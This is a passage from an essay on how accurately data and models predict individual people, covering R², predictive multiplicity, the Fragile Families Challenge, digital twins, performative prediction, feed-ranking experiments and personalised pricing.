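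Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of one another. The lender can expect about 100 defaults, and the true number will almost always fall between 70 and 130. This forecast is accurate for the group, but it doesn't show which borrowers will default. Good and bad luck largely cancel out across 1,000 people, but not for a single borrower, who either repays or doesn't. A lender could be right about roughly 90% of borrowers by predicting that everyone will repay, which requires no information about any individual.

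Researchers therefore often compare a model with a crude forecast that gives everyone the average. The usual measure is explained variance, written R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *yᵢ* is what happened to person *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the model's prediction, and *ȳ* is the average among the people whose data trained the model. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means only a small improvement on guessing the average. If that guess is typically off by 10 points on a pupil's exam mark, a model with an R² of 0.2 is typically off by about 9.

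Correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of variance that a straight-line forecast could explain, so a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9%. *What correlations mean for individual people* (Mõttus, 2022) converts correlations into the accuracy of guesses about individuals. If we sort people into thirds by job performance and guess blindly which third someone is in, we will be right 33.3% of the time. If we also know which third the person is in for conscientiousness, we will be right about 40.5% of the time. Knowing their conscientiousness improves a guess about their health by only 1.4 percentage points.

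When two measures correlate at the level psychologists usually find, about 40% of people who score in the top third on one also score in the top third on the other. An employer might still use a test that correlates this weakly with job performance, because about 1,200 of 3,000 recruits with top-third scores would be strong performers, compared with about 1,000 if it chose recruits at random. But the test would describe any one recruit poorly, since the other 1,800 would not be strong performers.

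### When equally good models disagree

A bank may also find that several models predict equally well overall but disagree about particular people, which is called predictive multiplicity. For example, two models tested on the same 100 past borrowers could make the same number of errors, but about different people.

| Borrowers | What they did | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Repaid | Approve | Approve |
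| 10 | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 | Defaulted | Approve | Approve |
| 8 | Repaid | Approve | Refuse |
| 8 | Repaid | Refuse | Approve |
| **Right decisions** | | **88** | **88** |

The bank has no reason of accuracy to prefer either model, yet its choice decides the outcome for 16 borrowers, all of whom repaid.

Models that are almost equally accurate can make conflicting predictions about the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) examined this in data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. Across all the nearly-as-good models, 44% of people could have received a different prediction from at least one. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the idea to risk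 scores and shows that the conflicts can disproportionately affect marginalised people.

More accurate models reduce this problem. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no outcome only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. In the table, each model is wrong about 12 borrowers, so they could disagree about at most 24. If each were wrong about two, they could disagree about at most four. Meanwhile, a bank could run several good models and have its staff review the applicants on whom they disagree. Marx and colleagues think that people whose predictions conflict should be able to contest them.

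### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the best-known test of how well rich data predict individual lives, a competition described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, interviewing their families and teachers and visiting their homes. Researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether a parent had been laid off or taken part in job training.

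The teams trained their models on the outcomes of half of the families. The organisers tested the final entries on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen. This was somewhat easier than forecasting the future, because the teams knew how other children of the same age had turned out.

The 160 teams that made valid entries used many different methods, but none predicted well. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many other entries. It used the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related.

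The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and when one team predicted a child's outcome badly, the others usually did too. So a different model would have predicted few of these children's outcomes much better, though small differences between models can still matter to someone close to a cut-off.

Because the six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). Even for height, almost all of the model's accuracy came from two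 facts, the child's sex and height at nine.

For the median outcome, the chosen model's R² was only 0.01 higher than a single-variable model's. But Cantrell and colleagues tested standard methods on half of the sample, and they leave open how well newer methods would do, including models first trained on many other tables of data.

### Inferring traits from online traces

Predicting a child's grades six years ahead is hard. Researchers have had more success predicting what people are like now, which is often what companies want to know about their customers. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, studied the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Their model distinguished gay men from straight men in 88% of cases and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

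These figures are for comparisons between two people. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model rated the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. Picking out gay men from a whole population is harder. Suppose 500 of 10,000 men are gay, and software correctly classifies 88% of the gay men and 88% of the straight men. It would flag 440 gay men and 1,140 straight men as gay, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

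Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*, compared software's judgments of people's personalities with those of their friends. Predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, against 0.49 for a friend's ratings. This gives some support to Kurzweil's slogan about Google knowing us better than our partners do, but the predictions still leave more than two-thirds of the variance in those answers unexplained.

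Language models have made such inferences easier, because nobody has to train a special model first. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave several models the posts of Reddit users and asked them to guess facts such as age, income and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that suggests he lives in Melbourne.

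Personality leaves less definite clues than a home town does. Most people score near the middle on personality tests, so a model can get a low average error by guessing near the middle for everyone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examines whether models can improve on that guess by reading a person's writing. It uses the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits. In many set-ups, the models' answers stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 gave the most convincing individual results, though only for some traits. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this test may understate what newer models can do.

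### Digital twins

Researchers have also tried to simulate whole people with digital twins, which are language models given information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Early results were encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises work by J. S. Park and colleagues, who built twins from interviews. These twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. A score of 1 would mean that the twins matched people's answers as well as people match their own when they retake the survey. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74.

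Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test using new questions. They built digital twins of Americans who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on the scale, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 would score 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others tended to have twins that did too.

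| What the twin was built from | Accuracy for individuals | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model without personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers thus made the twins better at ranking people but hardly any closer to what each person said. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might give 3 for both. Twins built from the full data might give 3 and 5, which are in the right order but still both one point off.

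The twins' average answers were also inaccurate, differing from the real averages by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking ten people at random. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, got better results for groups. They built personas from Dutch people's survey answers before 2023 and compared them with the same people's later answers. The personas brought the overall spread of answers closer to the real one, especially on stable attributes and values, but remained limited at predicting individuals.

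The twins in Peng and colleagues' study also varied less than real people on 94% of outcomes, and they were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. A service that relied on them would probably work worst for unusual people.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results, so a stronger model isn't enough by itself. Better ways of using the data may help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which survey answers matter for a given task. Its evidence supports using the method for new people and new products, but only within one pricing task, though that may be the task that matters to companies interested in surveillance pricing.

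### Why forecasts are so often right and so often wrong

In *Predicting the past*, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) argues that predictions are both "too often right" and "too often mistaken". They are often right because people mostly go on as before and behave much like those around them. Some come true partly because people act on them. Predictions can also seem more accurate than they are because successes get publicity and failures get little attention.

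*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives an example of misleading accuracy. Models can appear to predict a scientist's future h-index well, mainly because the index, a score based on how many well-cited papers she has written, accumulates over her career. A scientist who has a high score today will still have one in five years, but this reveals little about whether her next idea will be good.

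Innerarity thinks predictions fail because they treat people as instances of patterns. He cites a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud that treated mistakes on forms as attempts to cheat, when some claimants had struggled with the website. He also thinks that past data can't capture a break with the past, that a tendency to do something is different from doing it, and that a democracy has to treat its future as open. He accepts that extrapolation is useful for consumption, credit and some illnesses.

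He is right about breaks with the past, but a forecast can allow for a small chance of one, as it could with the shop assistant who walked out. He also goes too far when he says that more data provide information only about types of people, not about the individual. A child's height at nine is a fact about that child, and it greatly improves a forecast of her height at 15.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues against risk profiling, by which it means estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. It argues that machine learning can never solve some prediction problems, including who will commit a crime or benefit fraud. It says some systems have no plausible basis, such as software that infers character from faces, while others would need data that nobody will ever have. It accepts that traffic, or how busy a shop will be, can be forecast reasonably well.

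Amnesty cites Rotterdam, which used a model based on 315 pieces of information to rank about 30,000 benefit claimants by their risk of fraud. Rotterdam investigated around 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. The city's evaluation found that the model was only slightly better than choosing people at random.

This is a good reason to have scrapped Rotterdam's model, but it doesn't show that no model could work. Amnesty also relies on the Fragile Families Challenge, whose organisers say its results apply directly to only six outcomes in one study. The argument about missing data is stronger. Giving a million more records to a crime model that learns from arrests would only make it better at predicting arrests. Amnesty's case for banning risk profiling in policing, migration and social security doesn't depend on accuracy alone, since Amnesty holds that even a highly accurate system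 could violate human rights law.

### Limits that may shrink and limits that may stay

Commentators have offered several explanations for the Challenge's poor scores. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists incomplete theories of child development, too few families for machine learning, and outcomes that are inherently unpredictable. To separate such causes, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split a model's expected squared error into two parts:

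$$E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

A model has to give the same prediction for all children whose records *X* are identical, and the best it can do is predict their average outcome. Its error has two parts. Irreducible error is how much these children's real outcomes *Y* vary around that average, and learning error is how far the model's prediction *f̂(X)* is from the average. Data on more children reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each child reduce irreducible error, but they can increase learning error because fewer children will have similar records.

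Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. The winning model predicted that Lola's grades would average 3.04 out of 4, but they averaged 3.75. When she was small and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and no question in the survey covered this. Hennessey did far worse than predicted. She had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

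More detailed data could have reduced both errors, so "irreducible" only means irreducible with the data at hand. Years of stored conversations with an AI assistant might include the neighbour and the fights.

Bella was a happy child whose father died after the survey's last visit before age 15. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Records of her first nine years could not have included these events, but a forecast updated monthly would have taken them into account soon afterwards. This kind of limit depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts to do better over very short periods, or where an earlier value of the same thing is a good guide. Much commercial profiling is easier for these reasons. A streaming service, for example, only needs to predict what someone will watch tonight.

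A model can estimate the odds that a woman will have a child in the next three years, but it can't detect a decision she hasn't made yet. If she has decided, asking her may be the simplest way to find out. Cantrell and colleagues cite Sivak and colleagues (2026), who found that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than official records covering far more people, largely because the survey included people's intentions.

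### Accuracy and the claim

Inaccuracy is a good objection to many current uses of profiles. An organisation that wants to act on a forecast about someone's life several years ahead should first show that the forecast is accurate enough for that purpose and more accurate than a simple rule. But the objection is already weak against a shop that predicts next week's purchases, and it will weaken elsewhere as models and data improve.

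Objecting that a forecast is inaccurate can also backfire. If a school's forecast about Lola is wrong, the school can respond by collecting more data, including who looks after her in the mornings, and her family might reasonably prefer the inaccurate forecast to that.

The argument from respect doesn't weaken as predictions improve. Suppose a lender's model gets better, so that 95 out of 100 refused applicants would have defaulted, rather than 30. Only five can now complain that the lender was wrong about them, so the exception reading of the claim protects fewer people. But all 100 can still ask what they could do to change the decision, and they can't learn that from the model's accuracy. Accuracy does affect what the lender can afford to offer. At 30%, the lender might start an applicant on a £500 loan, while at 95% it might ask her to keep up a savings plan for six months first.

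## Whether profiles change the people they describe

A forecast can also become accurate because of what people do with it. Suppose a music app predicts that a teenager will like folk and plays her little else. If she grows fond of folk, the prediction will look accurate, though she might have grown just as fond of jazz if the app had played her that instead.

In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, an extract from a 2024 book, the ethicist Leuenberger warns that profiling can slowly turn people into whoever the software took them to be. She combines three mechanisms that need different evidence. People may take on a label, meaning a description of themselves that a company's actions imply. Their profile may narrow the options they can choose from. They may also lose the skill of choosing because software does it for them. Any of these could happen without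 the others. For example, a viewer can watch whatever a feed offers without ever learning how the company describes her.

### Taking on a label

Labels can change what people do. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* describes a classic study in which donors who were told they were charitable were more likely to give again than donors who weren't. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) tested whether an advert that contains no label can still act as one because the person knows why she received it.

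Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the researchers' experiments. They had 188 students browse the internet for ten minutes and then showed them all the same advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which offered "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". They told some students that the advert reflected their browsing and others that it reflected characteristics such as age and gender. The rest got no explanation. All the students then saw a discount coupon for the restaurant and said how likely they were to buy it.

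Students who thought their browsing had prompted the advert were more likely than the others to say it implied that they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to want the coupon. Those who thought it reflected their age and gender were no keener than those who had no explanation. All the students saw the same advert, so the difference came from what they believed about it. This makes sense because a student already knows her age, whereas an advert that supposedly responds to her browsing seems to reveal something about her.

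In another experiment, people who thought they were shown an advert for an environmentally friendly product because of their behaviour saw themselves as greener afterwards and were more interested in giving money to an environmental charity. This is better evidence of a changed self-image than the coupon result, because simply wanting the product more wouldn't explain an interest in donating.

The effect disappeared when the label was implausible, as when people with no interest in the outdoors saw adverts for outdoor products. Summers and colleagues concluded that the targeting has to be at least moderately accurate, so labels seem to strengthen tendencies people already have. Someone who hikes twice a year may start to think of herself as outdoorsy, but someone who never hikes probably won't. This is awkward for anyone who defends a profile by its accuracy, because accurate profiles are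 the ones that change people.

The students gave their answers soon after seeing the advert, so the restaurant experiment can't show whether anyone still felt sophisticated a week later. The advert also affected them only if they knew it was targeted. The advertising industry marks targeted adverts with a small blue triangle called AdChoices, partly to reassure people about privacy, but surveys suggest that few people know what it means. If more people understood it, the adverts might influence them more. Engelmann and colleagues feared that showing users their profiles could have a similar effect, though only about a fifth of the people they surveyed expected to re-evaluate themselves. The advert experiments give some reason to think that people underestimate this effect.

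A credit score that its subject never sees can't influence her in this way, and people who do see a label can reject it. Leuenberger's *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* (2024) describes people as fitting new information into the story they tell about their lives or finding a reason to dismiss it. A man whose friend calls him introverted can ask why and think back over how he behaved at her party, but if a technology company calls him introverted, he may not know which data it used and so has little basis for disputing the label. Leuenberger adds that even a label he rejects may leave him wondering whether it fits. In one example, a man who likes crocheting learns that Google has categorised him as female and wonders whether he should find another hobby.

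Some people want a label to change them. The Smoke Free app encourages smokers to think of themselves as non-smokers, and someone who installs it presumably hopes this will work. The crocheting man did not ask for a label to change him.

### Choosing from what is shown

Narrower options can affect people who never see a label. Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is about. The bank that trained a model on past borrowers treated their data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption. Write *θ* for the numbers that define a company's model, and *D(θ)* for the distribution of data that people produce once the company uses that model. The company's expected loss, called the performative risk, is then:

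$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here *z* is one person's data, including what they end up doing, and *ℓ* is again the loss function. The model appears twice in the formula because it both makes the predictions and affects what people do. A company can therefore reduce its loss by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict.

Suppose a woman picks sport for 55% of the videos she watches on a video service, and her choices next month will depend 70% on this taste and 30% on the mix the service shows her. The service predicts that she prefers sport and fills 80% of her page with it. Sport will then make up 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 80% = 62.5% of her choices. The forecast that she prefers sport was only just true before, and now it looks much better confirmed.

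| Sport on her page | Sport among her choices | How often the service is wrong if it always predicts sport |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 68.5% | 31.5% |

The service makes fewer mistakes as it shows her more sport, without learning anything new about her. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of the available models. In this example, the optimal model would show her only sport.

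*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this from performative stability. A model is stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data produced by its own use. Suppose the service shows 80% sport to everyone it expects to pick sport more than half the time, and 20% to everyone else. It starts with a forecast of 55% for the woman, sees her pick sport 62.5% of the time, and raises the forecast to match. The new forecast is still above half, so her page and her choices stay the same. Her choices now match the forecast every month, and the service has no reason to suspect that she would pick less sport if it showed her less.

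The same rule pushes similar people apart. A viewer who picks sport 52% of the time would move to 60.4%, and one who picks it 48% of the time would move to 39.6%. Sorting by the service would widen the gap between them from four points to more than 20. A researcher who saw only the later figures might conclude that the service had found two quite different kinds of viewer.

Companies can reach a stable model without aiming for one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the data its last version produced leads to a stable model if the loss function is smooth with a single clear minimum and people's behaviour doesn't change too sharply when the model does. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general result for models that update as data arrive. If such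 a model does about as well in the long run as the best fixed model would have done in hindsight, it will converge to stability however people respond to it. So a company that only tries to keep its forecasts accurate may well end up with a model that fits behaviour it helped to produce.

The sport example leaves open whether the service has changed the woman or only her viewing. If her taste stays at 55% sport, her viewing will return to that level once her page does. But if each month's taste starts from what she watched the month before, and the service keeps showing 80% sport, her share will rise to 62.5%, then 67.8%, then 71.4%, and eventually approach 80%. The service would then have changed what she likes. The 30% figure is also invented, and someone with settled tastes might hardly respond at all. Only experiments on real users can show how large such effects are and whether they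 last.

### Switching feeds on and off

To test whether ranking changes people, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one during the 2020 US election. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users engaged less with the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the academics detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube also found little evidence that people end up in "filter bubbles" of content they already agree with.

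Gauthier and colleagues suspected that removing a ranked feed was the wrong way to test its effects, because those effects might persist after the feed was gone. In summer 2023 they ran an experiment on X that tested both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off. They paid active American users, 76% of whom already used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

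| Outcome | After switching to the ranked feed | After switching to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

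The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. All the effects of switching to the ranked feed are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching away from it are. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events, the ranked feed moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This is a small change, roughly from the middle of a group to its 55th percentile, but it happened in only seven weeks. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either direction.

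People's choices about whom to follow help explain why the effect went only one way. The ranked feed showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users started following these accounts, whose posts they would then keep seeing in a chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This is closer to the version of the sport example in which the change lasts. It also suggests that laws that let users switch off ranking may do less for people it has already influenced.

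Another possible explanation is that people who started on the chronological feed may differ from other users, for example by caring more about control, since they had chosen it over X's default. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, and the results held, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. The comparison for switching to the ranked feed also involved only about 1,200 people. The comparison for switching away involved more than 3,700, so a small sample is an unlikely reason for its finding no effect.

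The experiment is weaker evidence for Leuenberger's fear that people turn into their profiles. It compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, and ranking depends on more than the user's profile. Posts in the ranked feed had far more likes, whoever was looking at them. X's ranking also raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, which a feed that only reflected its users would be unlikely to do. The users who changed their minds moved towards what the platform promoted, which was not necessarily what their own data predicted.

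But part of the result fits her view. The ranking promoted activists from a user's own side more than activists from the other side. Opinions also seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and Independents, who were probably more receptive to conservative posts. As with the adverts, people seem to have moved further in a direction they already leaned.

Ranking can also affect hostility between the parties. In a 2025 experiment, another independent team used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or party hostility up or down within X's ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that this did change how people felt about the other party. The team had chosen the posts most likely to have this effect, so the experiment is better evidence of what ranking can do than of what X's own ranking does.

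### The skill of choosing

Leuenberger's remaining worry is that people who constantly let software find their music, careers or political candidates may forget how to find them themselves. She draws on existentialism, the philosophy associated with Jean-Paul Sartre, which holds that people have no fixed nature and create themselves through their choices. If that is right, a person who blindly follows recommendations, even good ones, gives up some of the responsibility for who she is. Leuenberger also thinks that people develop partly through bad choices. For example, someone may take up a new hobby because she moved to a city that makes her unhappy, a move no sensible recommender system would have suggested.

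The best evidence that unused skills decline comes from research on learning. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which some students had an AI tool that would solve their practice problems. These students did better on the practice problems than students without the tool, but worse on a later test in which nobody could use AI. Cash and colleagues add that existing skills may also decay without practice.

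Choosing a film, unlike solving a set problem, has no right answer. A student who can't solve the problem has clearly lost something, but it is less clear what a viewer has lost if she likes what she watches. She may have become worse at predicting what she will enjoy, or less willing to risk a disappointing evening. Researchers could test this by taking recommendations away from some long-term users and counting how often they abandon films they picked themselves. People also practise choosing when they decide what to cook or whom to ring, so the worry is more serious for someone who asks an assistant about those things too.

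Recommendations can also help people choose. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommender systems affect users' ability to be their authentic selves for better and for worse, and self-understanding is central to this account of authenticity. For example, a man who sees how many gardening videos he has watched this winter may realise that he wants an allotment. Leuenberger accepts that services could design recommendations to broaden people's horizons, but she thinks that in practice they don't. She advises putting the recommendations aside from time to time, which seems reasonable, and people would lose very little by doing so if she is wrong.

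### Forecasts that nobody can check

Predictions can also change a person's life by influencing other people's decisions, whatever she thinks of herself. In their podcast, Véliz and Green discuss a job applicant whom an algorithm judges unemployable. Véliz, who also argues that acting on such forecasts is disrespectful, says that most employers use much the same algorithm or data, so the others reject the applicant too. She doesn't get a job, and the company can cite her unemployment as proof that it was right.

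The size of this effect depends on how much employers' filters have in common. Suppose ten employers each shortlist 20% of applicants. If they judged independently, an applicant would have an 89% chance of making at least one shortlist (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they all used the same filter, her chance would be 20%, because anyone rejected by one employer would be rejected by all ten. Real employers are somewhere in between, because even employers that judge separately tend to agree about very weak candidates.

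The company's proof also confuses doing the job well with being hired. The filter was supposed to predict the applicant's performance, but her unemployment shows only that nobody hired her. Véliz describes a man whom employers reject whenever he applies through the normal channels, although senior people at technology companies who know his work make him excellent offers. She suspects his CV is unusual. His case shows that a string of rejections is poor evidence that someone lacks ability, though one case can't establish how often filters make this mistake.

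A prediction that makes itself true deserves less credit than one that would have come true anyway. If a bank manager starts a rumour that a rival is about to collapse, and customers withdraw their money until it does, nobody would praise his foresight. Yet, as *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* puts it, "it is difficult to fault a true prediction," and a long run of true predictions is even harder to fault.

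Matsumi and Solove think that algorithmic predictions raise four problems that make them hard to contest. One is the fossilization problem. According to TeachPrivacy, the blog of Solove's training company, predictions project the past into the future and make it harder for people to escape their past. Véliz gives the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon tried out. Most of Amazon's successful candidates had been men, and the tool marked applicants down if their CVs mentioned something like a women's soccer team.

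The unfalsifiability problem is that nobody can show that a forecast is false before the event. The preemptive intervention problem is that a decision based on the forecast can prevent anyone from ever learning whether it was right. Solove discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant challenged an algorithm's prediction that he was at high risk of reoffending. He argued that it rested on statistics about other people and had led to a longer sentence. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge because the judge had the final say on the sentence. While a defendant like Loomis is in prison, nobody can learn whether he would have committed a crime outside.

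A prediction can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which decisions based on it help to make it true. For example, a rejected applicant's long search for work leaves a gap in her CV, and the next employer's filter may count the gap against her.

These problems are worst in combination. A borrower can't refute a 30% forecast of default by repaying the loan. A regulator could still check many such forecasts together against the share of borrowers who defaulted, but not if the lender refused them all loans.

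Acting on a forecast can also make it look less accurate than it was. If a school gives a tutor to a pupil it predicts will fail, and she passes, the forecast will look wrong even though it may have been accurate and useful. If they judged their models only by results, the school might scrap a good one and the employers with the shared filter would keep a bad one.

Hildebrandt reviewed a draft of Matsumi and Solove's article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. She noted that others had made most of these points before, and that information doesn't have to be true to count as personal data under the GDPR, so the law can cover a forecast that nobody can yet verify. Matsumi and Solove suggest that predictions about people should have an expiry date. This would help the applicant if employers kept using the score behind her first rejection for years, but not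 if each employer ran the same filter on her CV afresh.

An employer can test its filter by interviewing some of the applicants it rejects. If the filter rejects 1,000 people, the employer could interview 30 of them at random, without telling the interviewers what the filter had predicted. If the interviewers want to hire ten of the 30, the filter is probably turning away hundreds of good candidates. A lender could similarly make small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. A court has much less freedom to experiment, because a mistake could keep someone in prison for no good reason or get somebody else hurt.

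## Limits on personalised prices, feeds and assistants

Employers and lenders can choose to test their own forecasts, but legislators have begun to restrict what companies may do with profiles. These limits have a drawback, because personalisation often gives people things they want.

### What customers gain and lose

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Sun, Yuan and colleagues, reports an experiment with Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, which stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for 555,800 randomly selected customers. These customers clicked on far fewer recommendations and bought much less than customers whose homepages stayed personalised. The system also concentrated its recommendations on fewer products, presumably because popular goods are the safest guess without personal data, and sellers of niche goods suffered most.

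Sales measure Alibaba's gains better than its customers' gains, since some customers may have avoided purchases they would have regretted. But a fountain pen collector probably misses the small sellers who disappeared from her page. Ignoring profiles narrowed the range of products on the homepage, which fits poorly with the open-options reading of the claim to be treated as unpredictable. That reading requires services to keep options available that a profile would rule out.

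Personalised prices are harder to defend, because the seller can use them to charge some people more. Suppose an online course costs nothing extra to run for each additional student. Of 150 interested people, 100 would pay up to £20 and 50 would pay up to £50. If the company must charge everyone the same price, £20 brings in £3,000 and £50 brings in £2,500, so it charges £20. If it can tell who would pay more, it charges those 50 people £50, which is £30 more each.

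Now suppose that 100 people would pay up to £50 and only 50 would pay at most £20. The best single price is £50, which brings in £5,000, and the other 50 go without the course. With personalised prices they could buy it for £20, and nobody would pay more than before. So whether customers gain or lose depends on what the company would otherwise have charged.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) tested personalised prices with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. They first offered customers randomly chosen prices, then used the results to set personalised prices and tested those too. Compared with the most profitable single price, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19%. More than 60% of customers were better off, but the rest lost enough that customers as a whole were worse off.

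The 60% figure makes personalisation look slightly better than it was, because it compares personalised prices with the most profitable single price, and ZipRecruiter had been charging much less than that. Moving to that single price would have raised its profit by 55% without any personal data. A customer counted as gaining may therefore still pay more than she used to. On the other hand, Dubé and Misra found that customers' overall welfare may even rise if gains to the worst-off count for more. Their customers were also businesses, and a company paying extra to advertise a job is less worrying than a parent paying extra for nappies.

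### When nobody can compare

A shopper who sees only her own price can't tell whether she gains from personalised pricing. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that this isolation is a wrong in its own right. They call it epistemic fragmentation, meaning that people have little or no access to what others see. People at a seminar know that everyone in the room is hearing the same talk, but someone watching a video that YouTube recommended doesn't know who else got the recommendation, or what other people got instead.

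Milano and Prunkl connect this with hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for what happens when people can't make sense of an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, whose treatment at work had no name at the time. She came to understand it only after speaking to Lin Farley at Cornell University, whose students had been comparing similar experiences. Farley and her students coined the term "sexual harassment" for such treatment.

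A woman who sees only adverts for low-paid jobs has no group in which to compare her experience with other people's. She would have to wonder whether everybody sees the same jobs, and most people never do. It took an experiment to find that users who set their gender to female in Google's advert settings saw fewer adverts for highly paid jobs. Even someone who knows that discrimination happens may not recognise it in her own case. If an employer tells her that she lacks a qualification, she may accept this, even if figures on all the applicants would show that the employer turns away most people like her. Milano and Prunkl add that these obstacles fall hardest on groups who already suffer discrimination, which is why they call the result an injustice.

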